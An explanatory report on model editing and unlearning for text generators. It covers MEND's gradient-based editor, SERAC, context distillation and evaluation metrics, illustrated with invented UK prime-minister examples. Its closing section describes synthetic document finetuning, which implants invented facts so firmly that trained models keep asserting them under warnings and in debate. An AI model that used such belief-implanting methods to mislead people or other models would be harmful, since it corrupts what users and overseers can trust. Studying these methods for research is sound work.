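# Model editing and unlearning for generative models with many correct outputs

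## What changes when the right output is a text and not a class label?

Model editing and unlearning both alter a machine-learning model after training. Editing changes what the model outputs about one particular thing, for example by replacing an outdated fact. Unlearning removes something the model learned from its training data, such as a private address or the text of a copyrighted book. Both should leave the rest of the model's behaviour unchanged, without requiring the model to be retrained from scratch.

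Model editing and unlearning are easiest to define for a model that has one right output for each input. A language model can have many right outputs for the same input, and how it produces text helps explain where the definitions become hard to apply.

### How a language model produces text

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given an input x, the model assigns a probability to each token in the vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a whole output y, with the tokens y₁ to y_T, is the product of these single steps:

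p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T−1)

The last token is normally a special end marker, so "Boris" and "Boris Johnson" are different outputs, each with its own probability. The probabilities of all possible outputs add up to one.

Turning these probabilities into a text requires a rule for picking tokens. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) surveys many such rules. The simplest is greedy decoding, which picks the most probable next token at each step until it reaches the end marker. Sampling draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same question can get a different answer each time. A setting called temperature adjusts these probabilities. Close to zero it gives greedy decoding, at one it leaves the probabilities unchanged, and above one it makes unlikely tokens more frequent. Under any of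 these rules, the model continues from its own earlier tokens, which is called free generation.

In teacher forcing, the tester instead feeds the model the correct preceding tokens from an existing text at every step. If the text is "Boris Johnson", the model receives "Boris" and the tester looks at the probability of "Johnson", even if the model would have started with "Theresa" on its own. Training normally works this way too. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, and it usually lowers −log p(y | x), which raises the probability of the example text.

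The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which also comes up often, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the average, over outcomes drawn from the first distribution, of the logarithm of the first distribution's probability divided by the second's. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

### What an edit should do

Since the early papers, work on model editing has used the question "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" as its example. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the editor MEND, describes a hypothetical model trained in 2019 that still prefers "Theresa May" to "Boris Johnson". The edit request consists of the question and a target output, "Boris Johnson". An editor takes the request and the model's parameters and returns new parameters.

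Mitchell and colleagues asked for three properties:

- reliability: the edited model gives the target output on the question that was in the request;
- generality: it also gives the right output on related inputs, such as "Who is the UK PM?";
- locality: its outputs on unrelated inputs, such as a question about Messi's team, hardly change. They defined this as a small KL divergence between the model before the edit and the model after it.

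Plain fine-tuning on the single example tends to fail on the last two, because the model overfits to that example.

The answer in the example is long out of date. Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025), in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, used a newer version in which Keir Starmer replaces Rishi Sunak, but that is also out of date. Andy Burnham took office on 20 July 2026, according to the government's page *The Rt Hon Andy Burnham MP* (2026), so the invented cases below use his name.

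### What unlearning should do

An unlearning request divides the training data into a forget set, which holds the examples whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, which holds the rest. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) gives the usual definitions of exact and approximate unlearning. Exact unlearning reruns the original training procedure on the retain set alone, so the forget set has no influence on the resulting model, called the retrained reference model. Approximate unlearning starts from the existing model and tries to come close to that reference without retraining.

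A researcher can train the reference model for a small classifier and compare against it, but this is rarely possible for a large language model. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the scale of the training data and outside auditors' lack of access to proprietary datasets. The retain set may also be unavailable. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) cites storage, privacy and access limits, and instead uses data related to the forget set plus general text.

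Qiu and colleagues also write that the main difference between editing and unlearning is that editing aims for a predefined state of knowledge, whereas unlearning removes information "without necessarily replacing it". This matters a good deal for a text generator, which will still produce some text after the removal.

### A fact-checker and a text generator

Some models read a claim and output either "true" or "false". Mitchell and colleagues edited one trained on the fact-checking dataset FEVER, choosing each new label at random with equal odds. Suppose the claim is "Andy Burnham is prime minister of the UK" and the target output is "true". The model has no third answer and only one way to output "true", so the tester can check the edit by comparing the probabilities of the two labels. The edit has worked if "true" is more probable.

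The same paper formally defines an edit as successful on an input when the most probable output y equals the target output, and it averages this result over the original input and its rephrasings. The definition also covers text, since the target may be "a class label or sequence of tokens". But the fact-checker's most probable output is the one with the larger of two probabilities, while a text generator's has to be found among all the strings that the vocabulary allows. This creates three difficulties.

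**Many strings are acceptable.** "Andy Burnham", "It's Andy Burnham" and "Andy Burnham, who took over from Keir Starmer in July 2026" are all correct answers, but a target output specifies only one of them. An exact-match test counts the others as errors. A more lenient test needs a rule for which answers to accept, and the definition doesn't include one.

**A model splits its probability among all the acceptable strings.** *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) describes this effect in multiple-choice tests. When GPT-3 was asked for the most populous nation in North America, it ranked "USA" above "Canada". When the rare form "U.S. of A." replaced "USA", it ranked "Canada" higher. The options still meant the same thing, but most of the probability for the right country was now on strings that were not among the options.

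An invented example shows what this can do to the check of an edit. Suppose that an edited model gives these probabilities when asked who the prime minister is:

| Whole output | Probability | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Andy Burnham | 0.25 | yes |
| It is Andy Burnham | 0.20 | yes |
| The prime minister is Andy Burnham | 0.15 | yes |
| Keir Starmer | 0.30 | no |
| All other strings together | 0.10 | no |

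The edit has failed under the formal definition, because the single most probable string is "Keir Starmer". But correct answers together hold 0.60 of the probability, twice as much as the old name, so a user who samples from the model will get a correct answer three times out of five on average. If a tester samples from the same model and accepts only the exact target "Andy Burnham", the success rate drops to one in four.

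Dividing probability among synonyms does not always change which answer ranks first. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), a reply to Holtzman and colleagues, measures the competition as the probability of all synonyms of an answer minus the probability of the listed form, summed over the listed answers. In the table, this difference is 0.60 − 0.25 = 0.35 for Burnham and 0 for Starmer. The paper also shows that the competition cannot change the top answer if the probability on unlisted strings is smaller than the gap between the two best listed answers. With "Andy Burnham" and "Keir Starmer" as the listed answers, the gap is 0.05 and the unlisted strings hold 0.45, so the condition fails. If the model had given "Andy Burnham" 0.70 and "Keir Starmer" 0.10, the remaining 0.20 could not have reversed the order, even if all of it belonged to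 Starmer.

**There are too many possible texts to find the most probable one by scoring them all.** The textbook Dive into Deep Learning calculates that with a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens and outputs of ten tokens, an exhaustive search would have to score 10⁴⁰ sequences, while greedy decoding needs 100,000 evaluations. Real vocabularies and answers are often larger. Measuring locality exactly is infeasible for the same reason, because the KL divergence between two distributions over whole texts would require a sum over all those texts, so researchers estimate it.

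Greedy decoding is the usual substitute for finding the most probable string, but it chooses one token at a time and can return a different string. The four outputs listed in the table begin with different words. Assuming the remaining 0.10 is spread thinly over other openings, "Keir" is the most probable first token, and greedy decoding gives the wrong answer. Suppose the correct answers were instead worded "Andy Burnham", "Andy Burnham MP" and "Andy Burnham of the Labour Party", with the same probabilities. "Keir Starmer" would still be the most probable string, but "Andy" would have a probability of 0.60 as the first token, and greedy decoding would give a correct answer. Whether the edit passes therefore depends on how the correct answers begin.

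For some models, finding the top-scoring output doesn't require exhaustive search. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found the top-scoring output for every sentence of an English–German translation test set. Beam search, the common approximate method, which keeps several partial outputs at once, missed that output in most cases, even when it kept 100. But the top-scoring output was the empty string for more than half of the sentences, so finding it was not much use either.

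A highly ranked output can also have a very small share of the probability. In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (2020), 1,000 random samples from English–German models contained the beam-search translation for fewer than half of the sentences in the test domain. Welleck and colleagues compare this to a slightly biased coin with a 0.51 chance of heads. The most probable sequence of 100 throws is 100 heads, but that is not a typical result. These experiments concern translation models from several years ago, and the rate of empty outputs may not carry over to a current chat model, but a current model's most probable string can still be unrepresentative of what it usually writes.

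A tester can calculate the probability of a given string with little compute. *Sequence Transduction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2012) noted that this is much easier than finding the most probable output. Teacher forcing provides this probability, which partly explains why tests based on it are popular. These tests cover only the strings the tester thought of, and the model may well write others.

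### Three ways for an output to be open

The right output of a text generator can be open in at least three ways, and not all of them are about wording. A remedy for one may be useless for the others.

The prime minister question has one correct answer that can be worded in many ways. Because all the acceptable strings name the same person, a tester can list aliases or group outputs by meaning. In the table, grouping gives 0.60 for Burnham and 0.30 for Starmer, which leads to the correct verdict.

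Some open tasks, such as writing an opinion, a biography or a computer program, have many different good answers. Two good biographies of Andy Burnham may have hardly a sentence in common, because one deals with his years as mayor of Greater Manchester and the other with his time in Parliament. Two correct programs may use different algorithms. Grouping answers by meaning does not help, since the good answers differ in meaning. Searching for the target string does not help either, because a sound biography of his early career need not mention that he is prime minister, while a bad one may mention it and contradict it two sentences later. The good answers all meet some standard, which Welleck and colleagues write as an "acceptability" score over outputs, or over sets of outputs when the user also wants variety. They concede that it is typically unclear how to measure this score in practice.

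*ReLearn* (2025) defines forgetting by the condition that the unlearned model's output on a question from the forget set must not equal the old answer. It doesn't specify what the output should be instead. A refusal meets the condition, and so do a false name, an empty output and a row of nonsense words. A rewording of the old answer also meets it, even though it leaks the information the method should have removed. In principle, the right output is whatever a reference model retrained without the forget set would give, but that might surprise the person who made the request. Suppose the forget set consists of everything written about Burnham becoming prime minister. Asked who the prime minister is, a model trained without it might well answer "Keir Starmer", fluently and wrongly. Whether that is better than a refusal depends on what the user wants from unlearning, and comparing strings cannot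 settle that.

Editing and unlearning therefore involve two largely independent choices, how to specify the target and how to check the output. The target can be a single string, a description of acceptable text, a passage, a refusal or a whole distribution over outputs. The check can be the probability of a given string under teacher forcing, or a judgement of text that the model generates freely. For example, an editing method may receive only the string "Andy Burnham" but be tested on whether a page of generated biography is consistent with it. An unlearning method may receive no target output and be tested only on whether the model still gives the old answer. A method can score well on a narrow check even if its target was poorly specified, and it can fail a strict check for missing a target it was never given.

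## How does MEND edit a text generator?

MEND (Model Editor Networks with Gradient Decomposition) works with the simplest kind of target output, a single string. Mitchell and colleagues designed it to avoid the overfitting of plain fine-tuning. MEND takes the change that fine-tuning would make to the model and uses a small neural network to modify it before applying it. The network learns to do this from many practice edits before it makes real ones.

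### From the target string to new weights

Suppose the edit request consists of the question "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" and the target output "Andy Burnham". MEND feeds both to the model under teacher forcing and computes the loss

L = −(1/T) × [log p(y₁ | x) + … + log p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T−1)]

The loss is the average negative log probability of the T target tokens. Its gradient contains one number per parameter, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased. Fine-tuning moves each parameter a little in the direction opposite to its gradient, usually many times.

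MEND changes only a few of the model's weight matrices. The released code, *MEND* (Mitchell, 2022), selects six of them in GPT-J, a text generator with six billion parameters. They are the two feed-forward matrices in each of the last three blocks. (The feed-forward part of a block processes each token position separately.)

At one token position, a matrix W turns an input vector u into an output vector Wu. If δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to that output, the gradient for W at this position is the outer product δuᵀ, a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is δᵢ × uⱼ. For example, when u = (1, 2) and δ = (3, −1), the rows of the gradient are (3, 6) and (−1, −2). The full gradient for W is the sum of these products over all token positions. The standard procedure for computing gradients already produces u and δ at each position, and these two vectors are enough to reconstruct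 their product.

MEND's editing network therefore works on u and δ instead of the full gradient. For a square matrix with d = 10,000 rows and columns, the gradient has 100 million entries, while u and δ together have 20,000. A single linear layer that maps one full gradient to another would need 10¹⁶ weights, far more than any language model has. A layer that maps 20,000 numbers to 20,000 numbers needs 400 million. The default settings in the code split this layer into two thin matrices with an inner dimension of 1,920, which reduces the count to 2 × 20,000 × 1,920 = 76.8 million. Matrices of the same shape also share one editing network, apart from small learned adjustments for each.

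The network first standardises u and δ, using means and standard deviations from its training. It then outputs two vectors of the same sizes, the pseudo-activation ũ and the pseudo-delta δ̃. At the start of training it passes the standardised vectors through unchanged, so it begins close to the ordinary gradient and learns how to depart from it. The new weights are

W̃ = W + α × (sum over positions of δ̃ũᵀ)

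where α is a step size that MEND also learns, one for each matrix. Fine-tuning would subtract the gradient, but the code adds the transformed version, and the network can learn whichever sign it needs.

To see why transforming the vectors helps, consider what the edit does to some other input v of the same matrix. With a single token position, the new output is

W̃v = Wv + α × δ̃ × (ũ · v)

The dot product ũ · v determines how strongly the edit affects this input, and δ̃ determines the direction in which the output moves. Suppose an unrelated question produces v = (2, 0). With the original u = (1, 2), the dot product is 2, so the edit also affects the unrelated question. If the network replaces u with ũ = (0, 2), the dot product of ũ with v is 0 and with the original u is 4, so the edit affects only the question about the prime minister. Real vectors have thousands of dimensions, and the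 network has to produce a ũ that works for the rephrasings as well as the original question.

MEND applies this update once. It does not check whether the model now gives the target a higher probability than the alternatives, and it does not repeat the update if the edit fails.

### What the editing network learns

In each training step, MEND makes a practice edit to the language model, tests the edited model on a related input and an unrelated text, and uses the results to improve the editing network and the step sizes. It restores the language model's original weights before the next practice edit. Mitchell and colleagues report that training takes less than a day on a single GPU, even for models with more than ten billion parameters.

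The training loss has two terms:

L_MEND = c_e × L_e + L_loc, with c_e = 0.1

L_e is the average negative log probability of the target tokens, computed with the edited model on the related input. It rewards generality because the network achieves a low loss only if an edit to one wording of a question also works on another. In the code, L_e does not include the original wording, so it rewards reliability only indirectly.

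L_loc encourages locality, again by penalizing the KL divergence between the original and edited models. To estimate it, the code takes an existing unrelated text, compares the two models' next-token distributions at every position under teacher forcing, and averages the results.

In an invented example, the edited model gives "Andy" a probability of 0.8 on a rephrased question, and then "Burnham" a probability of 0.9. Treating each name as one token, L_e is −(log 0.8 + log 0.9)/2, or about 0.164. On the unrelated text, the original model splits its probability 0.7 to 0.3 between two next tokens and the edited model splits it 0.6 to 0.4, so L_loc is about 0.022. The total loss is 0.1 × 0.164 + 0.022 = 0.038, and more than half of it comes from the modest shift on the unrelated text. With c_e = 0.1, then, training strongly pushes the network to avoid side effects.

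L_loc compares whole distributions, so it needs no correct answer, and a model that spreads its probability over many good continuations only has to keep doing so. L_e, by contrast, rewards the probability of one string. The edited model from the table in the previous section gave "Andy Burnham" a probability of 0.25, two other correct wordings 0.35 together and "Keir Starmer" 0.30. Suppose a further edit moved all of the 0.35 to "Andy Burnham" and left Starmer's share alone. The negative log probability of the target, which L_e measures, would improve greatly, from 1.39 to 0.51, but a user would still get a correct answer 60% of the time.

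In practice, an update may well also raise the probability of the other correct wordings, since they contain the same name as the target, but the loss does not require this.

### The targets in the three tasks

Mitchell and colleagues tested MEND on three kinds of task. Only one of them asks for text longer than a short answer.

| Dataset | Task | Target output | Related input | Measure of side effects |
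|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | judge a claim | a random label, true or false | the claim in other words | fall in accuracy on other claims |
| zsRE | answer a question | a plausible alternative answer | the question in other words | fall in accuracy on other questions |
| Wikitext | continue a passage | ten tokens sampled from distilGPT-2 | the passage with part of its beginning cut off | rise in perplexity on other texts |

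On FEVER, the random label matches the model's existing verdict about half of the time, so an editor that did nothing would succeed on roughly half of the original claims. A high score is therefore less impressive than it looks, although an editor still has to avoid changing the verdicts that it should leave alone.

For zsRE, a collection of short factual questions, MEND's code picks the target answer at random from a list of alternatives, which need not be true. For most models, the code measures side effects on a different dataset, Natural Questions. Its annotators could give more than one short answer, but the code keeps only the shortest as the reference. Accuracy therefore falls if an edit changes the model's answer to an unrelated question from that reference to an equally good wording. Accuracy stays the same if the edit replaces one wrong answer with another, even though that is a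 side effect.

The Wikitext task is closest to open-ended generation. Mitchell and colleagues built about 68,000 pairs, each with a Wikipedia passage and a ten-token continuation sampled from distilGPT-2, a small model. They used the same continuations as targets for editing much larger models. In an invented example, the passage describes Andy Burnham's schooling and the continuation is "and later moved to London, where he joined a". The editor has to make the model continue the passage with exactly these words.

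This evaluation tests whether an editor can steer a model to one arbitrary continuation, not whether that continuation is correct. An edit succeeds if the model reproduces the sampled text, even if that text is false or clumsy. Any other continuation counts as a failure, even if it is true, better written and consistent with the target. An unlikely continuation does show that the edit caused the change, since the model would hardly have produced those ten tokens otherwise. But a user who wants to correct a fact in a biography rarely cares exactly which ten tokens come next.

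The generality test is also weaker here than on the question datasets. To make the related input, the code removes a random number of tokens from the start of the passage, up to half of the text before the target. The related input always keeps the words directly before the target, and it is identical to the original input when the code removes no tokens. An editor can therefore do well by tying the target to the last few words before it, so the test doesn't measure whether the edit would hold if someone described the same events in different words.

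### What counts as a successful edit

The paper defines edit success by comparing the target with the edited model's most probable whole output, but finding that output is infeasible for a ten-token continuation.

Mitchell's code uses a different test. It feeds the edited model the related input and the target under teacher forcing, then finds the most probable next token at each target position, given the correct preceding tokens. The edit succeeds only if these tokens match the target at every position. The released code may differ in details from the version that produced the paper's numbers.

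Under this strict rule, an edit passes exactly when greedy decoding on the related input would begin with the target string (ignoring ties). If the target's first token is the model's top choice, greedy decoding picks it. The model then predicts the second token from the same context as in teacher forcing, so if that token is also the top choice, greedy decoding picks it too. The same holds for each later token in the target.

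The same would not be true of a score that averages over tokens. Suppose an edited model's top choice is wrong only at the third of ten positions. The average is 0.9, because teacher forcing replaces the wrong token with the correct one before the model predicts the next. In free generation the wrong token stays, and the rest of the text may be completely different. The two scores can be far apart. If a model got each token right 88% of the time, independently, it would get all ten right only 28% of the time (0.88¹⁰).

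An edit that passes the strict test can still fail the paper's definition, because the greedy output need not be the most probable string. The edited model may also rarely produce the target when sampled. If the top token at each position has a probability of 0.4, a sampled text will contain the full ten-token target about once in 10,000 attempts.

For the question-answering models, T5 and BART, the target includes the end marker, so the model has to stop after the answer. On Wikitext, the target is the last ten tokens of the example, so an eleventh token could contradict them without affecting the score. The MEND paper does not test edits in free generation or in longer texts, but other researchers did, and their results come later in this report.

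The paper's definition also counts the original input, but the code by default records success only on the related input. A success figure from this code therefore measures generality, but not how often the edit worked on the exact request.

The other figure is drawdown, which measures side effects. On FEVER and zsRE, it is the drop in accuracy on unrelated inputs after the edit. On Wikitext, it is the increase in perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token, and lower is better. A model that gave every correct next token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10.

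Perplexity suits open-ended text better than accuracy does, because a model can give the actual next word a reasonable probability without ranking it first. However, the code draws the unrelated texts at random. An edit that makes Burnham prime minister and also changes his birthplace to Edinburgh would hardly affect the average, because few of the texts mention him.

### The results from 2021

On GPT-J, MEND had an edit success of 0.88, compared with 0.80 for fine-tuning. Its drawdown, the increase in perplexity on unrelated text, was 0.031, about a quarter of fine-tuning's 0.125. Both increases are small. For a model with a perplexity of 10, a rise of 0.031 would lower the average log probability per token by about 0.003.

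Fine-tuning was a reasonable baseline in this comparison. By default, the code fine-tunes until the target passes the strict test on the original input, up to a maximum of 100 steps, whereas MEND takes a single step. But the success figure comes from shortened passages, a variation that was included in MEND's training but not in fine-tuning. This may explain part of MEND's advantage. That is a legitimate benefit of a learned editor, but it may not extend to variations absent from its training.

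On distilGPT-2, an older learned editor called ENN (Editable Neural Networks) did better than MEND, scoring 0.93 to MEND's 0.86. ENN trains the language model in advance to make it easier to edit, while MEND leaves the model unchanged until someone requests an edit. The case for MEND rested more on how well it scaled. The project page for *MEND* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the only approach that effectively edited models ranging from tens of millions to over ten billion parameters.

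That claim and the scores date from 2021. GPT-J and distilGPT-2 are text generators without the training that makes a chat model answer questions, and both are much smaller than current models. The scores also measure only one edit at a time, because the code starts from the original model for each test example.

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) tested MEND on a far larger batch, using it as a comparison method for 10,000 edits to GPT-J. MEND collected the gradients from all the requests and passed them through its editing network together, which took about 98 seconds. ROME, which makes edits one after another, took 12.29 hours, or about four seconds per edit. These times exclude the training of MEND's editing network and don't measure how many of the edits worked.

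### Other editors

Later tests compare MEND with other methods. Most of these methods are also designed to make one given string more probable, and they differ mainly in where they store the change.

- **KE (KnowledgeEditor)** is another learned editor. A small network reads the question, the old answer and the new one, and uses them to rescale and shift the fine-tuning gradient of the target string.
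- **ENN** makes the edit with an ordinary gradient step on the target string. Its advance training of the language model includes a penalty for moving away from the original model's outputs.
- **FT-M** is a form of fine-tuning that changes one feed-forward layer. It computes the loss only on the tokens of the target string and masks out the prompt.
- **ROME (Rank-One Model Editing)** searches for a vector that makes the target string probable when the model processes the subject of the fact. It then changes one feed-forward matrix so that the subject produces this vector. For GPT-J, the default is a search of 20 steps at layer 5, with short texts placed before the prompt so that the edit also works in other contexts.
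- **MEMIT** extends ROME to thousands of facts at once and spreads the changes over several layers. It too searches for vectors that make the target strings probable.
- **GRACE** leaves the original weights alone and stores a vector for each edit, which it trains on the target string. When a later input produces an activation close enough to that of the edited input, the stored vector replaces the output of one layer.
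- **WISE** trains a copy of one feed-forward matrix on the target strings. For each new input, it uses the activations to choose between the copy and the original.
- **In-context editing** puts the new fact into the prompt, sometimes with examples of how to apply it. It changes no weights and has no training step that raises the probability of a given string.

KE, ENN, FT-M, ROME, MEMIT, GRACE and WISE therefore share MEND's limitation in how they specify the target. If the request contains "Andy Burnham", their objectives don't reward "It's Andy Burnham", except when a change that makes one wording more likely happens to do the same for the other. In-context editing leaves the wording to the model, which has to infer a good answer from the stated fact.

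## How can an edit be specified without giving the exact answer?

MEND and similar editors need a target string, but a user who wants a chatbot to dislike bananas has no particular string in mind. Researchers have therefore tried specifying edits with a description of the behaviour, a piece of information for the model to learn, thousands of documents written as if the new fact were true, or a reward for good answers.

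### A description of the behaviour

SERAC, an editor from the team behind MEND, accepts requests such as "Topic: bananas. Sentiment: negative". Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, left the original model's weights alone and added three components:

- an edit memory, which stores the text of every request;
- a scope classifier, a small network that estimates how likely it is that a new input falls under a stored request;
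- a counterfactual model, a second language model that reads a request together with the new input and writes the output.

When someone asks "What do you think of bananas?", the classifier scores the question against every request in the memory. If the highest score, β, is below 0.5, the original model answers as if there had been no edit. Otherwise, the counterfactual model answers using the highest-scoring request.

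In the standard version, the classifier turns the request and the question into two vectors and sets β = exp(−d²), where d is the distance between them. SERAC switches models at β = 0.5, which corresponds to d² = log 2, or about 0.69. A question with d² = 0.2 has β = 0.82 and goes to the counterfactual model, while one with d² = 1.5 has β = 0.22 and goes to the original model. Because SERAC retrieves only one request at a time, a question about both bananas and vaccines can reflect only one of two stored opinions.

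The developers train the classifier on pairs of requests and inputs, labelled 1 if the request should apply to the input and 0 if not. They train the counterfactual model to raise the probability of example responses, given the request and the input. The targets are therefore still exact strings, as in MEND, but only for the training requests. After training, a user can name a new topic without writing any responses.

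Mitchell and colleagues tested this on ConvSent, a dialogue dataset with 15,989 topics. Most of the topics are names from zsRE, and the rest are noun phrases such as "ghost hunting". BlenderBot, a chatbot with three billion parameters, generated ten example responses per sentiment for each topic by answering questions such as "What is your negative opinion of bananas?" The responses did not always express the sentiment in the question, so a separate classifier relabelled them. Training made responses with the requested sentiment more probable and those with the opposite sentiment less probable. The test used topics absent from training.

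ConvSent has no single correct response to match, so the score compares probabilities under teacher forcing. Let l⁺ be the edited model's average log probability per token on BlenderBot's responses with the right sentiment, and l⁻ its average on those with the wrong sentiment. Let l⁺_base be the original model's average on the right ones. Then:

sentiment score = 1 / (1 + exp(l⁻ − l⁺))

topic score = min(1, exp(l⁺ − l⁺_base))

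edit success = sentiment score × topic score

For example, if l⁺ = −2, l⁻ = −5 and l⁺_base = −2.5, the sentiment score is 0.95 and the topic score is 1. If the edit had damaged the model so that l⁺ = −6 and l⁻ = −9, the sentiment score would still be 0.95, but the topic score would fall to 0.03. An unchanged model that favours neither sentiment gets 0.5.

| Editor | Edit success | Drawdown (KL divergence on other topics) |
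|---|---|---|
| MEND | 0.494 | 2.149 |
| ENN | 0.502 | 3.546 |
| Scope classifier, with the request in the original model's prompt | 0.506 | 0 |
| SERAC | 0.991 | 0 |

Only SERAC did better than chance. Plain fine-tuning was not applicable because the request contains no string to train on. The prompting result is probably out of date because the original model had just 90 million parameters, and a current chat model would very likely follow an instruction to dislike bananas.

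SERAC's score of 0.991 measures how the edited system rates responses that BlenderBot wrote in advance. Only a handful of samples show what the edited system writes itself. After the banana edit, it wrote in some samples that bananas are too sweet, and in one that it was allergic. The edit request gave no reasons, so the counterfactual model generated its own. After an edit to make the system positive about vaccines, it called them a good thing in one sample and continued "i don't agree with them, but i understand why they exist".

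The request also doesn't specify how far the edit should reach, such as whether a negative opinion of bananas should extend to banana bread. In SERAC, the scope classifier determines this. It was the weaker component on a harder question-answering task in the same paper, where it recognised 85.5% of the difficult inputs that an edit should affect, while the counterfactual model answered 98.7% of them correctly.

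### The distribution of a prompted copy

SERAC needs a second model to work out what follows from an edit request. The model being edited can often do this itself if the new information is in its prompt. Context distillation trains the model to respond the same way when that information is no longer in the prompt.

Padmanabhan, Onoe and colleagues (2023), in *Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation*, used this to teach models about new entities, such as a television series or a product. Their method has three steps:

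1. A generator model reads a one-sentence definition of the entity and writes five continuations of up to 40 tokens each.
2. A copy of the original model, the teacher, reads the definition followed by a continuation and predicts each next token.
3. The model itself, the student, reads only the continuation, and training moves its predictions towards the teacher's.

For a continuation with the tokens c₁, c₂ and so on, the loss is the average over positions j of

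KL( p(· | information, c₁, …, c_j) ‖ p(· | c₁, …, c_j) )

The first distribution is the teacher's and the second is the student's.

In an invented example, the information is that Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, and the continuation begins "Andy Burnham is the". The teacher gives the next token "prime" a probability of 0.5, "new" 0.3 and "UK's" 0.2. All three can lead to a true sentence. A student with the same three probabilities has a loss of zero. A student that gives them 0.9, 0.06 and 0.04 has a loss of 0.51, because it has concentrated on one wording. MEND's loss for a target that starts with "prime" would be lower for this second student.

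The average covers only positions after the entity's name. Before the name appears, the text doesn't identify the entity, so training the student there could change its predictions for unrelated text. The training texts therefore name Burnham first and then say something about him. A question such as "Who is the prime minister?" gives the role first and requires the student to produce the name, which the loss doesn't directly train it to do.

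The first benchmark asks for inferences from the definition. For example, a model learns that *Dracula* is a horror series and has to choose the best ending for "Dracula makes me". These are the results for GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion parameters:

| Method | Accuracy | Change in accuracy on other entities |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 34.1% | – |
| MEND | 41.8% | +0.3 points |
| Fine-tuning on the definition | 57.7% | −15.9 points |
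| Distillation, continuations by GPT-Neo | 61.8% | −1.6 points |
| Distillation, continuations by GPT-3.5 | 65.9% | −1.6 points |
| Definition in the prompt | 60.0% | none |

Distillation with GPT-3.5 did better than the prompt itself, perhaps because GPT-3.5's continuations added information that the definition didn't contain.

The second benchmark measures perplexity on real Wikipedia sentences about new entities, so it doesn't depend on a short list of options. On LLaMA-2-7B, distillation lowered perplexity from 8.6 to 7.8, while fine-tuning on the definition raised it to 9.0. Putting the definition in the prompt lowered it to 7.2, so distillation achieved a little over half of that gain.

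A further experiment on GPT-Neo varied the definition and the continuations separately. With the right definition and unrelated continuations, each preceded by the entity's name, perplexity fell from 31.0 to 26.7, close to the full method's 25.3. With the right continuations but a different entity's definition, perplexity rose to 33.6. The continuations therefore serve mainly as text on which to compare the two models, and most of the information comes from the teacher's predictions.

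The method works less well with false information. Padmanabhan and colleagues also tested it on CounterFact, a dataset of false statements such as one that puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome. On GPT2-XL, distillation succeeded on 79.3% of the edits and 68.0% of the paraphrases, compared with 100% and 95.3% for ROME. Distillation damaged neighbouring facts less than ROME did, but their score still fell a lot, from 53.7 to 22.8. One likely reason for the lower success rate is that a teacher may still give Paris some probability even with the false statement in its prompt, and the student then learns to do the same.

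These experiments used models with at most seven billion parameters that had not been trained to follow instructions. They measured multiple-choice accuracy and perplexity, and did not evaluate freely generated text.

### Documents that take the fact for granted

In synthetic document finetuning (SDF), the edit request is a "universe context", a description several paragraphs long of a world in which the new fact is true, with background and consequences. Anthropic researchers published the method in April 2025, and *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) developed it further and tested how far its effects reach. One of the paper's invented facts is that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is about 350°F.

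A language model reads the description and lists types of document, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. It then generates ideas for specific documents of each type, writes them and revises them once. In the main experiments, Slocum and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on 40,000 of these documents, each about 500 tokens long, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The synthetic documents cost about $80 per fact with the model they mostly used for writing. They started each synthetic document with a fixed tag, which they excluded from the loss. Without the tag and the web pages, the trained model tended to mention the new fact when answering unrelated questions.

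SDF uses the usual training loss for exact strings, but the model has to learn what the documents have in common rather than recite them. SDF also has a close mathematical link with distillation. The average of −log p over documents from some source equals the source's entropy plus the KL divergence from the source to the model. Training cannot change the entropy, so it reduces the divergence. Like distillation, SDF therefore moves the model towards another model's distribution, in this case over documents about the invented world, although it sees only samples from that distribution.

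Slocum and colleagues call a fact "deeply believed" if the model uses it in related contexts, keeps to it under pressure and represents it internally like real knowledge. Most of their tests call for open-ended text:

| Test | Example or procedure |
|---|---|
| Practical task | Write code for a smart oven |
| Indirect consequence | Describe temperature safety rules in commercial bakeries |
| Rough estimate | Estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment |
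| Open question | Answer a question about the fact itself |
| Warning | Answer after a notice that recent training included something false |
| Critique | Find the errors in a text that supports the false fact |
| Debate | Defend the answer for four turns against another model |

The maintenance budget is relevant because hotter ovens wear out sooner. Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each response fitted the false fact or the true one better. The researchers left out ambiguous responses, which can make a score look more decisive than the responses were. If 40 of 100 responses fit the false fact, 10 fit the true one and 50 are unclear, the score is 80%.

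For comparison, they put the false fact into a system prompt, using the most effective of 20 prompts written by Claude. They also used AlphaEdit, which edits weights directly, as ROME and MEMIT do. AlphaEdit cannot take a description of several paragraphs as input, so they split the description into single-sentence claims, each with an old and a new object (for instance, 350°F becomes 450°F).

Across 24 false facts, prompting and SDF both changed the models' answers on the practical tasks, the consequences and the estimates, except where a fact was absurd. AlphaEdit mostly failed, often changing one aspect of a fact without making the model's answers consistent. When warned or challenged in a debate, the prompted models often stopped asserting the false fact, while the SDF models usually kept to it and sometimes argued for it with details from the invented world. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B,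 longer reasoning of up to 1,200 tokens made almost no difference.

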